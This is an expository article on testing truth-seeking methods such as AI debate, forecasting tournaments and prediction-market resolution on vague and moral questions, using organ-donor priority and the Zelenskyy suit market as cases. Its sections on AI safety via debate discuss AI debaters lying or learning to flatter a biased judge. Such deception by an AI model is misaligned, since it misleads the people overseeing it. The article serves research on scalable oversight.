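# Evaluating truth-seeking methods on vague and moral questions

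## How truth-seeking methods are normally tested

An elicitation method is any procedure for getting answers from people or AI systems, such as a debate, a prediction market, an expert panel or a rule that pays people according to what they report. Many of these methods aim at true answers, and researchers usually test them by running them on questions with known answers and counting how often they get the answer right. Researchers call the known answer, which must be obtained independently of the method being tested, the ground truth.

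For many questions nobody has such an answer. For example, two people can agree on every medical fact about the organ waiting list and still disagree about whether registered donors should get priority if they later need a transplant themselves.

Forecasting tournaments score predictions once the outcomes are known. In summer 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran one between ten of its professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

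Expert panels take longer to test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, asked 169 people about long-term dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 near-term questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Nobody can yet score their predictions about the long-term dangers themselves.

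In a debate, two sides argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or an AI system, decides which answer or argument is better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of an AI model argue in front of people with no expertise in the subject. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (it did).

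### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

When a judge picks one of two answers, it is enough to measure accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right. Probabilities are harder to score, because a single event can't show whether a forecast of 80% was right or wrong. One check is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence.

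*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the standard form of the Brier score. Each forecast is scored as (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

- A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The same forecast for an event that does not happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

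Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. If she believes 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

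A forecaster can get a good score without thinking about any individual question. If only one question in twenty resolves "yes", a forecaster who knows only that can answer 0.05 every time. She will be perfectly calibrated and will score below 0.05. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares each model's score with the score from always answering with the base rate.

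All of these measures need the outcome, o, which forecasters can usually wait for. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, ranks a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts, and even a preliminary ranking requires at least 225 resolved questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, though the human predictions in the comparison date from 2024.

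When waiting will not settle a question, researchers may create a setting in which they can observe the answer. Nobody can observe whether an election result caused a slump, because nobody sees the same year with the other winner. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a way round this at the Forecasting Research Institute, where researchers use Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing, play on and observe the effect. This gives them answers to score predictions against, though they must assume that skill at such questions in the game carries over to the real world. The method cannot score answers to moral questions such as which rule for allocating organs is right, because replaying a game does not reveal the right answer.

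### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly, so it was meant for the questions that are hardest to score. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other, as Go programs do, and a true statement helps a debater win only if it persuades the judge.

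The proposal therefore depends on its claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." According to the proposal, experiments are needed to find out whether this holds in any particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the choice of a holiday as its running example. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no further answer, Bali wins. The debate deliberately skips nearly everything one could say about the two places. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but strong players will each steer towards their best line, so a single path through the tree is evidence about the rest.

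The theoretical support comes from an analogy with computing, in which a fast algorithm H that can check simple statements replaces the human judge. If one system proposes a solution x to a question q and H checks it, the pair can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If an opponent can then answer with any objection y, the first system wins only if some x survives every objection, meaning that H(q, x, y) = 1 for all y. With enough further rounds, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger than NP. PSPACE covers whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

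For example, suppose one debater states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which H can test.

Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. It could break down for moral questions. The dispute about primes ends in something the judge can check, but a dispute about organ donors might end with the two sides simply disagreeing about whether past willingness to give should count for more than present medical need, and it is not clear what checking that would involve.

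### The missing answer key

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains why debate is hard to test. People want to use debate on questions that have no other source of truth, because if there were one, they would train AI systems on it directly. But without another source, nobody can tell whether a debate produced the correct answer. The paper proposes starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and counting a debate as successful if the winner was telling the truth. Confidence that debate works on the remaining questions then has to come from extrapolating these results.

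That extrapolation matters a great deal because Irving and Askell think debate can amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out her bias might reach better answers than she could alone. If she instead welcomes whatever flatters her prejudices, she might reach worse ones, because the debaters will have learned to tell her what she likes to hear. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, but they don't know which side of it people are on. They therefore hope to find or train "superjudges", modeled on superforecasters. This raises the same difficulty as before, since researchers would ideally identify good judges without an answer key but need one to check whether their selection method works.

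In 2019, language models could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. AI systems now debate fluently, but the lack of an answer key is as much of a problem as it was then. Carro and colleagues explain that topics on which people hold strong prior beliefs, such as politically polarised ones, often lack an objective answer, which is why experimenters mostly keep to questions that have one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a rare experiment on subjective questions, observes that on these questions neither the debaters nor the judge have access to the truth. The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, draws on Irving and Askell's paper, and the institute's *Cognitive Science* assumes that each AI output has an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality". That assumption is reasonable for many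 tasks, but on a contested moral question, meaning a question of value on which informed and careful people still disagree, the existence of a knowable truth is itself in dispute.

### What a good test question needs

Irving and Askell list nine things to look for in a test question, four of which matter most. Askell had already presented most of the nine in a 2018 talk in London.

To test debate, experimenters need questions whose true answers they know, so that they can score the results. The false answer must be plausible. If the question is whether it is raining and the judge can look out of the window, the honest debater will always win and the experimenters will learn nothing about debate. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise the experimenters could ask the judge directly. The judge must also be able to check some facts. If two debaters have seen a coin land but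 the judge cannot see it, their arguments give the judge no basis for deciding between heads and tails.

Other items guard against misleading results. The full proof of an answer should be too long to fit into the debate, or a debater could simply recite it. Judges should not be able to spot human liars by tone of voice or hesitation, because an AI system would not give itself away like this. There must be enough questions and participants for statistical analysis. Irving and Askell would also like, but do not require, questions that touch on known biases and realistic subjects, including ethics.

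It is hard to meet all these requirements at once. A question has to be easy enough for the experimenter to be sure of the answer and hard enough for the judge to be fooled. Hiding information from the judge eases that conflict. The need for knowledgeable debaters is harder to meet, because experts are scarce and large samples need many of them. Experts also tend to have little practice at lying about their subject. The experiment has to establish whether honesty would win against the *best* available lie, so a clumsy liar makes honesty look stronger than it is. Askell also mentions that arguments about probabilities are important to test but very hard for people to judge.

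The need for a known answer also conflicts with the need for a realistic moral subject. The organ-donor question does well on most of the list. Both answers are plausible, specialists know much more than a lay judge, and some relevant facts are checkable, such as whether registrations rose where a priority rule was introduced. It lacks only a known answer, and better experimental design can't supply one because the experimenter doesn't know the answer any more than the judge does. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can say that a correct answer exists, but they can't give the experimenter an answer key that other informed people would accept.

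### Two trial debates

Irving and Askell describe some trials of their own, and these are useful mainly as pictures of what a debate looks like.

In one game, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge sees a blank screen. One player must lie. Both may draw rectangles and describe what is inside them, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. In the published example, the honest player says the animal is a dog and marks a long floppy ear. The liar marks a part of the same ear that looks pointed and says it is a cat's. The honest player marks a spot that shows only brick and says part of the head would be there if the ear were a cat's. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player then marks a rectangle that is all one colour and says it would contain an edge if that were true, and the liar resigns.

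One pixel is enough because the liar must support each lie with another about a smaller patch of the picture, until the players disagree about a spot that one of them can reveal. The honest player usually won in informal play. But Irving and Askell point out that a judge could easily spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which is harder for someone inventing a picture than for someone describing a real one. A human liar's difficulty with this task is weak evidence that an AI system would also find it difficult.

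In the other trial, two experts in quantum computing debated how fast a quantum computer could solve "satisfiability", the problem of finding whether any setting of a logical circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar claimed that a known algorithm solves it quickly. The honest debater said that the time needed almost certainly grows exponentially, and pressed for details of the algorithm until its steps broke the basic law that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one. Each debater could quote one sentence of Wikipedia, and the honest one chose a sentence about that law. Every judge sided with the honest debater.

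A lay judge who had followed the whole of an earlier expert debate, though, picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. The second debate went better after the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout. Two debates are very little evidence, and Irving and Askell warn readers not to treat the quantum transcripts as real data. Askell also told her audience that people seemed to move in the right direction, but "we don't really have enough data to say for sure."

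The quantum question also has no proven answer. The "truth" in that experiment was the answer both debaters privately believed, which matched expert opinion. Irving and Askell accept such agreement as approximate truth, good enough for an informative experiment. Contested moral questions have no such agreement to use in place of a proven answer.

### What changes with moral questions

Irving and colleagues had already conceded in 2018 that a person could trust debate for questions about cats and dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions. They worried that judges who started with a mistaken moral sentiment might not be open to persuasion. One partial remedy is to look for questions where part of the answer is uncontroversial. Irving and Askell give the example of an experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés, varying only whether the name sounded White or African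 American, and found that the name changed the response rate. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not matter, so an experimenter could test whether a few rounds of debate reduce its effect.

For the rest, Irving and Askell turn to reflective equilibrium, an idea from moral philosophy. In the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces to John Rawls, a person reaches this state by adjusting their judgments about cases and their general principles until they fit together. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but also that it would be fine to lie to save a life, has not reached it and will have to revise one of those beliefs.

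Irving and Askell use the term more loosely, to mean the answer a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, and every bias had been pointed out to them. They are not certain that real people have such an answer. They expect that even under these conditions, people and cultures would still disagree about which actions are good, and they want an AI system to recognise that disagreement and, if necessary, refrain from acting. They leave open whether some actions are objectively good, but say that this sense of "good" cannot yet be used as a training target.

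If people can still disagree after ideal reflection, testers can't treat disagreement between judges as a sign that a method has failed. A debate could bring two judges to the views they would each hold after ideal reflection, and they could still disagree about whether organ donors should get priority. A unanimous verdict wouldn't prove success either, since judges with the same blind spot will also agree.

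Irving and Askell hope that experiments can at least compare forms of debate. An experiment may never show that a given form finds the truth 90% of the time on questions that matter, but it might show that structure A is reliably better than structure B, and that ranking may hold on new questions even when the percentages do not. In practice, the ranking has to come from questions with known answers, and how far to trust it elsewhere depends on why A did better. Letting the judge ask questions seems to have helped in the expert debates by clearing up a misunderstanding, and a judge can misunderstand a question about organ donors just as easily. If A had won because it let debaters quote an encyclopedia, there would be much less reason to expect the advantage to carry over, since debaters can look up how many people registered as donors but not whether those people should get priority.

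## Finding out why an answer is unclear, and sharpening vague claims

Anyone testing an elicitation method on an unclear question should first find out why it is unclear, because the reason determines which tests make sense. Waiting for trial results will settle whether a new drug works, but it won't settle disagreements about whether a dark jacket and trousers that don't match make a suit, or whether registered organ donors should get priority for transplants.

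### Five reasons and a test for each

Often a question has an answer, but the people arguing about it don't know it. One way to test for this is to ask whether they would still disagree if they had all the facts. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. On April 9, 2021, the fact-checking site Snopes rated "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later another site, PolitiFact, rated the same claim "False". The sites didn't really disagree, since the ratings differed only because Snopes had published earlier.

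In other cases, an answer is unclear because the fact does not exist yet. We can test for this by trying to name a date or event after which everyone in the dispute would accept the answer. If nobody can name one, waiting won't help, even if the question sounds like a forecast.

A claim is vague if its words leave borderline cases, where neither yes nor no is clearly right. One can test for vagueness by rewording the question without the disputed word and seeing whether the disagreement disappears. For example, two people arguing about whether an outfit counts as a suit may agree about the jacket, the trousers and the missing tie, in which case they disagree only about how to use the word "suit".

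In a dispute about values, the two sides agree on the facts and definitions but still want different things done. Testers identify these disputes by elimination, so they can easily mistake a factual disagreement that nobody has noticed for a dispute about values.

The question may also rest on a false assumption, so that every available answer implies something untrue. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of the prediction market Polymarket, mentions a contract on who would win the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market's format allowed only one outcome to count as true. One can test for this problem by writing down what a person must already believe for any of the answers to make sense, then checking whether it is true.

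Looking for false assumptions and vague words before using the all-the-facts test saves work, because two people can't usefully imagine having all the facts about a question they read differently. The test also relies on people predicting their own reactions, which they may do badly, so it is safer to ask them to suppose particular facts and then answer the question again.

### Taking the organ-donor question apart

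"Should registered organ donors get priority for transplants?" is unclear for several reasons, one of which is that it assumes people choose to register. In Singapore and Chile, nobody has to register to get priority. People there count as willing donors unless they opt out, and priority goes to patients who have not opted out (Stoler, Kessler and colleagues, 2016, *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation With Organ Allocation Priority*).

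"Registered" and "priority" are both vague, and Israel had to define them for its 2008 priority law. *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* describes three levels of priority. The highest goes to living donors and to people whose parent, child or other first-degree relative donated organs after death. The second goes to people who have been registered donors for at least three years. The third, a small number of points, goes to close relatives of registered donors. The points break ties between patients with similar medical need, so someone who objects to a registered donor jumping ahead of a dying patient is objecting to a different policy.

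The factual part is whether such a rule produces more donors. *Incentivizing Organ Donor Registrations with Organ Allocation Priority* (Stoler, Kessler and colleagues, 2017) examines Israeli registrations from 1992 to 2013. Registrations rose after public campaigns began advertising the law in November 2010, and rose even more in the two months before a deadline, after which new registrants would have to wait three years for priority. Publicity, online registration and sign-up points at polling stations also raised the numbers, so the promise of priority can't explain the whole increase. The rush before the deadline is probably the best evidence that the promise itself had an effect, since people who did not care about priority had no reason to hurry. But some who hurried may only have registered earlier than they otherwise would have, and *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living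 Kidney Donation* notes that registrations fell once the deadline had passed.

Registering is not donating, though, and in Israel the family makes the final decision. The 2016 paper covers 2,244 adults whose families received a donation request between 1998 and 2015:

| | 1998–2010 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Families who consented | 45.0% | 55.1% |
| Potential donors who had registered | 5.7% | 11.2% |
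| Consent when the person had registered | 91.3% | 87.0% |
| Consent when the person had not registered | 42.2% | 51.1% |

Consent rose by ten percentage points, but Stoler and colleagues calculate that the growth in registration accounts for only about two of them. Nearly all the rest came from families of people who had never registered. Those families had their own incentive, because consenting gave them the highest level of priority. So the Israeli figures support priority for donors' families more than priority for *registered donors*, which is what the question is about.

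The comparison is also a simple before-and-after one in a single country. Consent had already reached 53.2% in 2009, before the campaigns, although the increase remains statistically significant when the researchers allow for a steady upward trend. The number of donors per million people barely changed, averaging 9.0 a year in 2006–2010 and 9.2 in 2011–2015. Stoler and colleagues reply that this number also depends on things the law can't affect, such as a fall in road deaths, and that it would probably have dropped without the law.

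We don't know whether some people registered to get priority and privately told their families to refuse. The small fall in consent among families of registered people might be a sign of this, but it could easily be chance.

The value part is whether past willingness to give should count at all. Stoler and colleagues say the law can be seen as fairer, because organs go preferentially to those who contributed to the pool and fewer people can take without offering to give. *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* raises ethical objections to the points. *Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* defends the points but reports the critic Berzon's view that medical need alone should be the highest priority. It also reports a worry about people whom publicity campaigns never reach. Although priority is only a tie-breaker, 32% of Israeli transplant patients in 2015 received their organ because of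 it.

To find out which part of the question a supporter is answering, a tester can ask her to suppose that the rule produced no extra donors. If she drops her support, her dispute with the critics is largely factual and the Israeli data are relevant to it. If she still supports the rule, she is defending reciprocity, and figures for donors per million won't change her mind.

### Three accounts of a borderline case

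Philosophers disagree about what a borderline case is, and their theories have different consequences for scoring. Imagine a row of a thousand outfits that begins with a three-piece business suit and ends with a tracksuit, each hardly different from the next. The first outfit is a suit and the last is not, but nobody can point to where the suits stop. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.6 that an outfit near the middle is a suit.

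According to epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Vagueness* (1994), the suits stop at an exact place, but we can't know where. The way people use the word "suit" fixes the line, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Williamson adds that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone who correctly calls an outfit just inside the line a suit would have said the same about its neighbour just outside, so she was right by luck. On this view the judge's 0.6 has a real Brier score, either (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 or (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, but no grader can find out which. Leaving the item out is sensible, as it would be for a forecast whose outcome was lost. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary usage could draw such an exact line.

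Kit Fine gave the classic statement of supervaluationism in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975). A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. One sharpening of "suit" might require matching cloth and another might not. A claim is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The middle outfit is then neither a suit nor not one, so the Brier formula has no outcome to use, and "undetermined" is the correct answer. Some claims about borderline cases are still true. If two outfits differ only in that one has matching trousers, every sharpening that counts the mismatched outfit as a suit also counts the matching one. A tester can therefore mark a judge wrong for calling only the mismatched outfit a suit. Supervaluationism also has the awkward result that "there is a last suit in the row" is true, although no particular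 outfit is the last suit.

Others hold that truth comes in degrees, so the middle outfit might be a suit to degree 0.6. A grader can then score answers against 0.6 instead of a yes-or-no outcome. The judge's 0.6 scores a perfect 0, a flat "yes" scores 0.16 and a flat "no" scores 0.36. But someone has to choose the 0.6, and it is hard to say what would make 0.6 right and 0.57 wrong. A degree of truth also differs from a probability. Being 60% confident that Zelensky wore an ordinary business suit yesterday is different from being certain that he wore something about 60% suit-like. The usual rules give an "and" statement the lower degree of its two parts, so "it is a suit and it is not a suit" is true to degree 0.4, though most people would call it completely false.

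Under all three theories, a majority vote about a borderline case doesn't amount to a known answer, so it is a mistake to mark a judge wrong just for siding with the minority, whichever theory is right. The edge of the borderline region is also blurred, which all three theories allow. People who agree that some outfits are undetermined will disagree about which ones.

### Writing a sharper question

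When vague words are the trouble, it is usually possible to replace them. Forecasters call the written rule for deciding an answer the resolution criteria. It should say what counts as yes, what counts as no, by what date, and on whose evidence. For organ donors, a sharper question might be:

*Two patients are equally good matches for a kidney, and their doctors judge their medical need to be equal. One had been on the donor register for at least three years before joining the waiting list. The other was free to register and never did. Should the registered patient get the kidney?*

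The next step is to list edge cases and decide each one. Israel's law has many. Children can't register. Someone might register on the day of a diagnosis, or register and then tell her family to refuse. A mother might give a kidney to her own son. *Points mean prizes* says that living donors qualify for the highest priority only if they didn't specify the recipient, so she would get no priority for donating, although shorter summaries of the law suggest that any living donor qualifies.

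Somebody must also be responsible for deciding cases the list misses, and everyone should know who that is before the answers come in. This can take a while. Israel's National Transplant Center spent four years turning the 2008 law into detailed rules for each organ.

Then independent raters should try the criteria on real or invented cases without talking to each other. They are not being asked who deserves the kidney. Their task is only to say whether each case falls under the rule. Suppose two raters read 100 patient files and mark whether each patient counts as a registered donor:

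| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 40 | 20 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 files, which sounds respectable until one asks how often they would have agreed by luck. Rater A says yes 60% of the time and rater B says yes 50% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the files and both would say no on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree on half. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

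κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here the raters should go through the 30 files they split on, find the words that caused the disagreement and rewrite them. If they then both answer yes on 50 of 100 new files, both answer no on 40, and disagree on the other ten, with each rater answering yes on five of those, agreement is now 90%, chance agreement is 50.5%, and kappa is about 0.80.

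Kappa can mislead when nearly all the cases are alike. Suppose both raters say yes to 88 files and no to only two, and their ten disagreements are again split evenly. They still agree on 90% of the files, but chance alone would give 87% agreement, so kappa drops to 0.23. A tester should therefore report the raw agreement as well, and choose files that include a fair number of hard cases and clear no cases. A high kappa also shows only that people apply the rule in the same way, which they could do even if the rule were bad.

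### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers apply written criteria to disputed claims, and two organisations sometimes check the same claim. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". Lim connects this lower agreement with politicians who choose ambiguous words on purpose.

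An archived Wikipedia article, *Fact checking*, gives Lim's counts. Of 77 shared statements, the organisations gave 49 the same rating and 22 a close one, so they agreed 64% of the time, or 92% if close ratings count as agreement. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reproduces the abstract of a working version, in which Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 and called it much lower than what social scientists accept when they classify material.

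Lee and colleagues reached a far more cheerful conclusion with more data. They used software to match Snopes articles to PolitiFact articles on the same claim between 2016 and 2022, and found 749 matches. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6%. Then they read the other 228 to find out why:

- In 98 cases Snopes had used one of its finer categories, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire", for which PolitiFact has no equivalent.
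- In 59 cases the sites had focused on different things. Both found that members of Congress had not raised their own pay by 21%, but PolitiFact said "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up.
- In 57 cases the claims were not really the same.
- In 13 cases Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had found it false.

That left one contradiction in 749. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and stripped of citizenship. Both sites checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes answered "Mostly True" because it took "anyone" to refer to them, while PolitiFact answered "Mostly False" because it took the word to cover any American.

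The 57 mismatched pairs should certainly be excluded, which raises the share of identical ratings to 75%. The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss, because deciding which part of a loosely worded claim matters most is a large part of judging it. It would therefore be too generous to conclude that fact-checkers almost never disagree. Still, the exercise is a good model for anyone testing an elicitation method. Reading the cases showed that the sites hardly ever saw the facts differently, although the 70% agreement rate alone would have suggested that they often did.

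### Yes or no, a scale, or "undetermined"

Forcing judges to answer yes or no makes their answers easy to score and stops them from avoiding a verdict by choosing a middle option. But it also makes a judge who is torn look the same as one who is sure, and it doesn't increase agreement much. When Lee and colleagues merged "False" with "Mostly False" and "True" with "Mostly True", the share of matching verdicts rose only from 69.6% to 74.2%.

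A graded scale keeps more information, but its middle grades can mean several things. A fact-checker might rate a sentence "Half True" because half of it is true and the other half false, because one of its words is a borderline fit, or because the evidence is thin. An "undetermined" option separates out the borderline cases if the instructions distinguish it from "I don't know". They could sensibly define it to mean that a careful person with all the facts could defend either answer under the written criteria. Judges may choose "undetermined" to avoid hard work, so testers should check how often each judge chooses it on cases with a clear answer.

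The choice of rating format can change which method looks best. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems. Developers normally validate such a judge by checking how well it matches human ratings, assuming each item has one correct rating. Guerdan and colleagues found that, on tasks where several ratings are defensible, the judges that performed best when raters had to pick one rating could be among the worst once the evaluation accounted for the other defensible ratings. This happens because people and AI judges may resolve the same ambiguity differently when forced to choose.

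Suppose, for example, that AI judges must say whether each of 100 messages is offensive. Sixty have a clear answer and 40 could reasonably go either way, and human raters who must choose tend to call those 40 offensive. Judge X also calls those 40 offensive but gets six of the clear messages wrong. Judge Y gets every clear message right but calls the other 40 inoffensive. Measured against the forced human answers, X scores 94% and Y scores 60%. If any defensible answer counts as correct, X still scores 94% but Y scores 100%.

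If many test questions have two defensible answers and the experimenters accept only one, a ranking of forms of debate may mostly reflect which form most often leads judges to the answer the experimenters chose. This matters because Irving and Askell hoped that experiments could at least rank forms of debate even where they can't measure accuracy.

### When money depends on a word

Fact-checkers can rate a claim "Half True", but a prediction market has to decide who gets paid. Every question on Polymarket comes with a written rule for settling it. According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, someone proposes an outcome once the result is known or the deadline passes, and anyone may dispute it for a limited time. If someone does, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer.

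Disputes are rare. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts them at about 1.5% of proposed outcomes. But they involve a lot of money and have become more common. According to Outlook Money, votes settled 230 contracts worth more than $1 billion in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

The best-known case is the Polymarket question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", on which traders exchanged $242 million in 2025. Zelenskyy, who usually dresses in military style, wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit in June. Nobody disputed what he wore, but *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders called it a suit while others objected that it wasn't a matching set or that he had no tie. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy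 Wore a Suit* notes that a community-run Polymarket account had itself described him as wearing a suit.

The first proposed answer was yes. After several disputes, the token holders settled on no. In the last round, 93.25% of the voting power went to "No Suit", 5.44% to "Yes" and 0.02% to "Unknown / 50-50", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

A vote of 93% is weak evidence that the case was not borderline. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens, so each has a reason to guess how the others will vote. They also had a precedent to guide them. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that in May the voters had ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. Someone with no opinion about the jacket could therefore still be fairly confident about the vote. Traders seem to have reasoned this way too,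 because "Yes" shares never rose above 20 cents on the dollar in the final days. By then the price was a forecast of how the voters would rule, and it was little evidence of whether the outfit was a suit.

Who votes also matters. Outlook Money reports that nine accounts cast about half of the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found at least one voter had money on the outcome in roughly one in five disputes.

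Several of the largest disputes of 2026 were also about the meaning of a single word. Polymarket decided that the United States' January military operation in Venezuela was not an "invasion" (Brow, *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'*). In June, an interim agreement with Iran led to a dispute in a $345 million market over whether the peace was "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

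Wen and colleagues gave AI models from 2024 and 2025 the rules of 549 markets that ended in dispute and 549 that did not. The best model told them apart only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that unclear rules are not decisive. But the result fits equally well with rules that seem clear until an awkward case arises, as "wear a suit" does until someone wears something that is almost a suit. If so, imagining awkward cases for the list of edge cases is more useful than polishing the wording.

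The same study found that AI models with web search matched the token holders' final ruling in up to 90% of 259 disputed markets. The models are therefore good at predicting the ruling, but this doesn't show that they or the voters are right about borderline cases.

### When sharpening changes the question

A precise rule can settle a dispute by answering a different question from the one people meant to ask. In early 2026 traders on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, had bet more than $50 million on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader. When reports of his death emerged on February 28, many of those who had bet on yes expected to be paid in full. Kalshi instead applied an exception for death, as Chepkova (2026) explains in *'Khamenei Out' Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*. The exception made the rule more precise, but the rule no longer matched what most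 people would understand by the market's title.

In the market about the company Strategy, the question changed after the event. Polymarket traders had bet on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), Polymarket added a note that same day that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and 98.6% of the voting power then went to "No". The sale itself was clear, but the note changed the question from whether the company had sold bitcoin to whether anyone could confirm the sale by the deadline.

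The two questions can have different answers, and when they do, a tester who uses the official outcome as ground truth will penalise a forecaster who was right about the sale. *Whether Is Not When* avoids a related problem by dating each event from the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, since the official settlement may come much later.

Researchers can check for this kind of replacement by showing the sharpened question to people on both sides before anyone knows the answer, and asking whether that answer would settle their original dispute. If they say no, the new question may still be worth asking, but its answer shouldn't be treated as an answer to the original question.

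It also helps to write several sharpenings and see whether a person's answer stays the same across them. The kidney question above treats priority as a tie-breaker. A second version could put the registered patient ahead of someone slightly sicker, and a third could put her ahead of someone who will die without this organ. Someone who gives the same answer to all three has a view that doesn't depend on what "priority" means. Many people would probably accept the tie-breaker and reject the third version. Getting everyone to agree on the tie-breaker through debate would be a real result, but it would leave open how much a promise to donate should count against another patient's greater need.

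## Testing a method on questions with known answers

Better wording can clear up a vague question, but it can't settle a dispute about values. One option, which Irving and Askell proposed for evaluating debate, is to test the method on questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge does not. Such tests are fairly easy to score, but it is much harder to justify extending the results to questions whose answers nobody can check.

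### Creating a gap in knowledge

Experimenters can hide information from the judge that the debaters have, or they can pick a judge with less ability or expertise. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from it. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% when they had no help, and AI judges got 76% right, compared with 48%.

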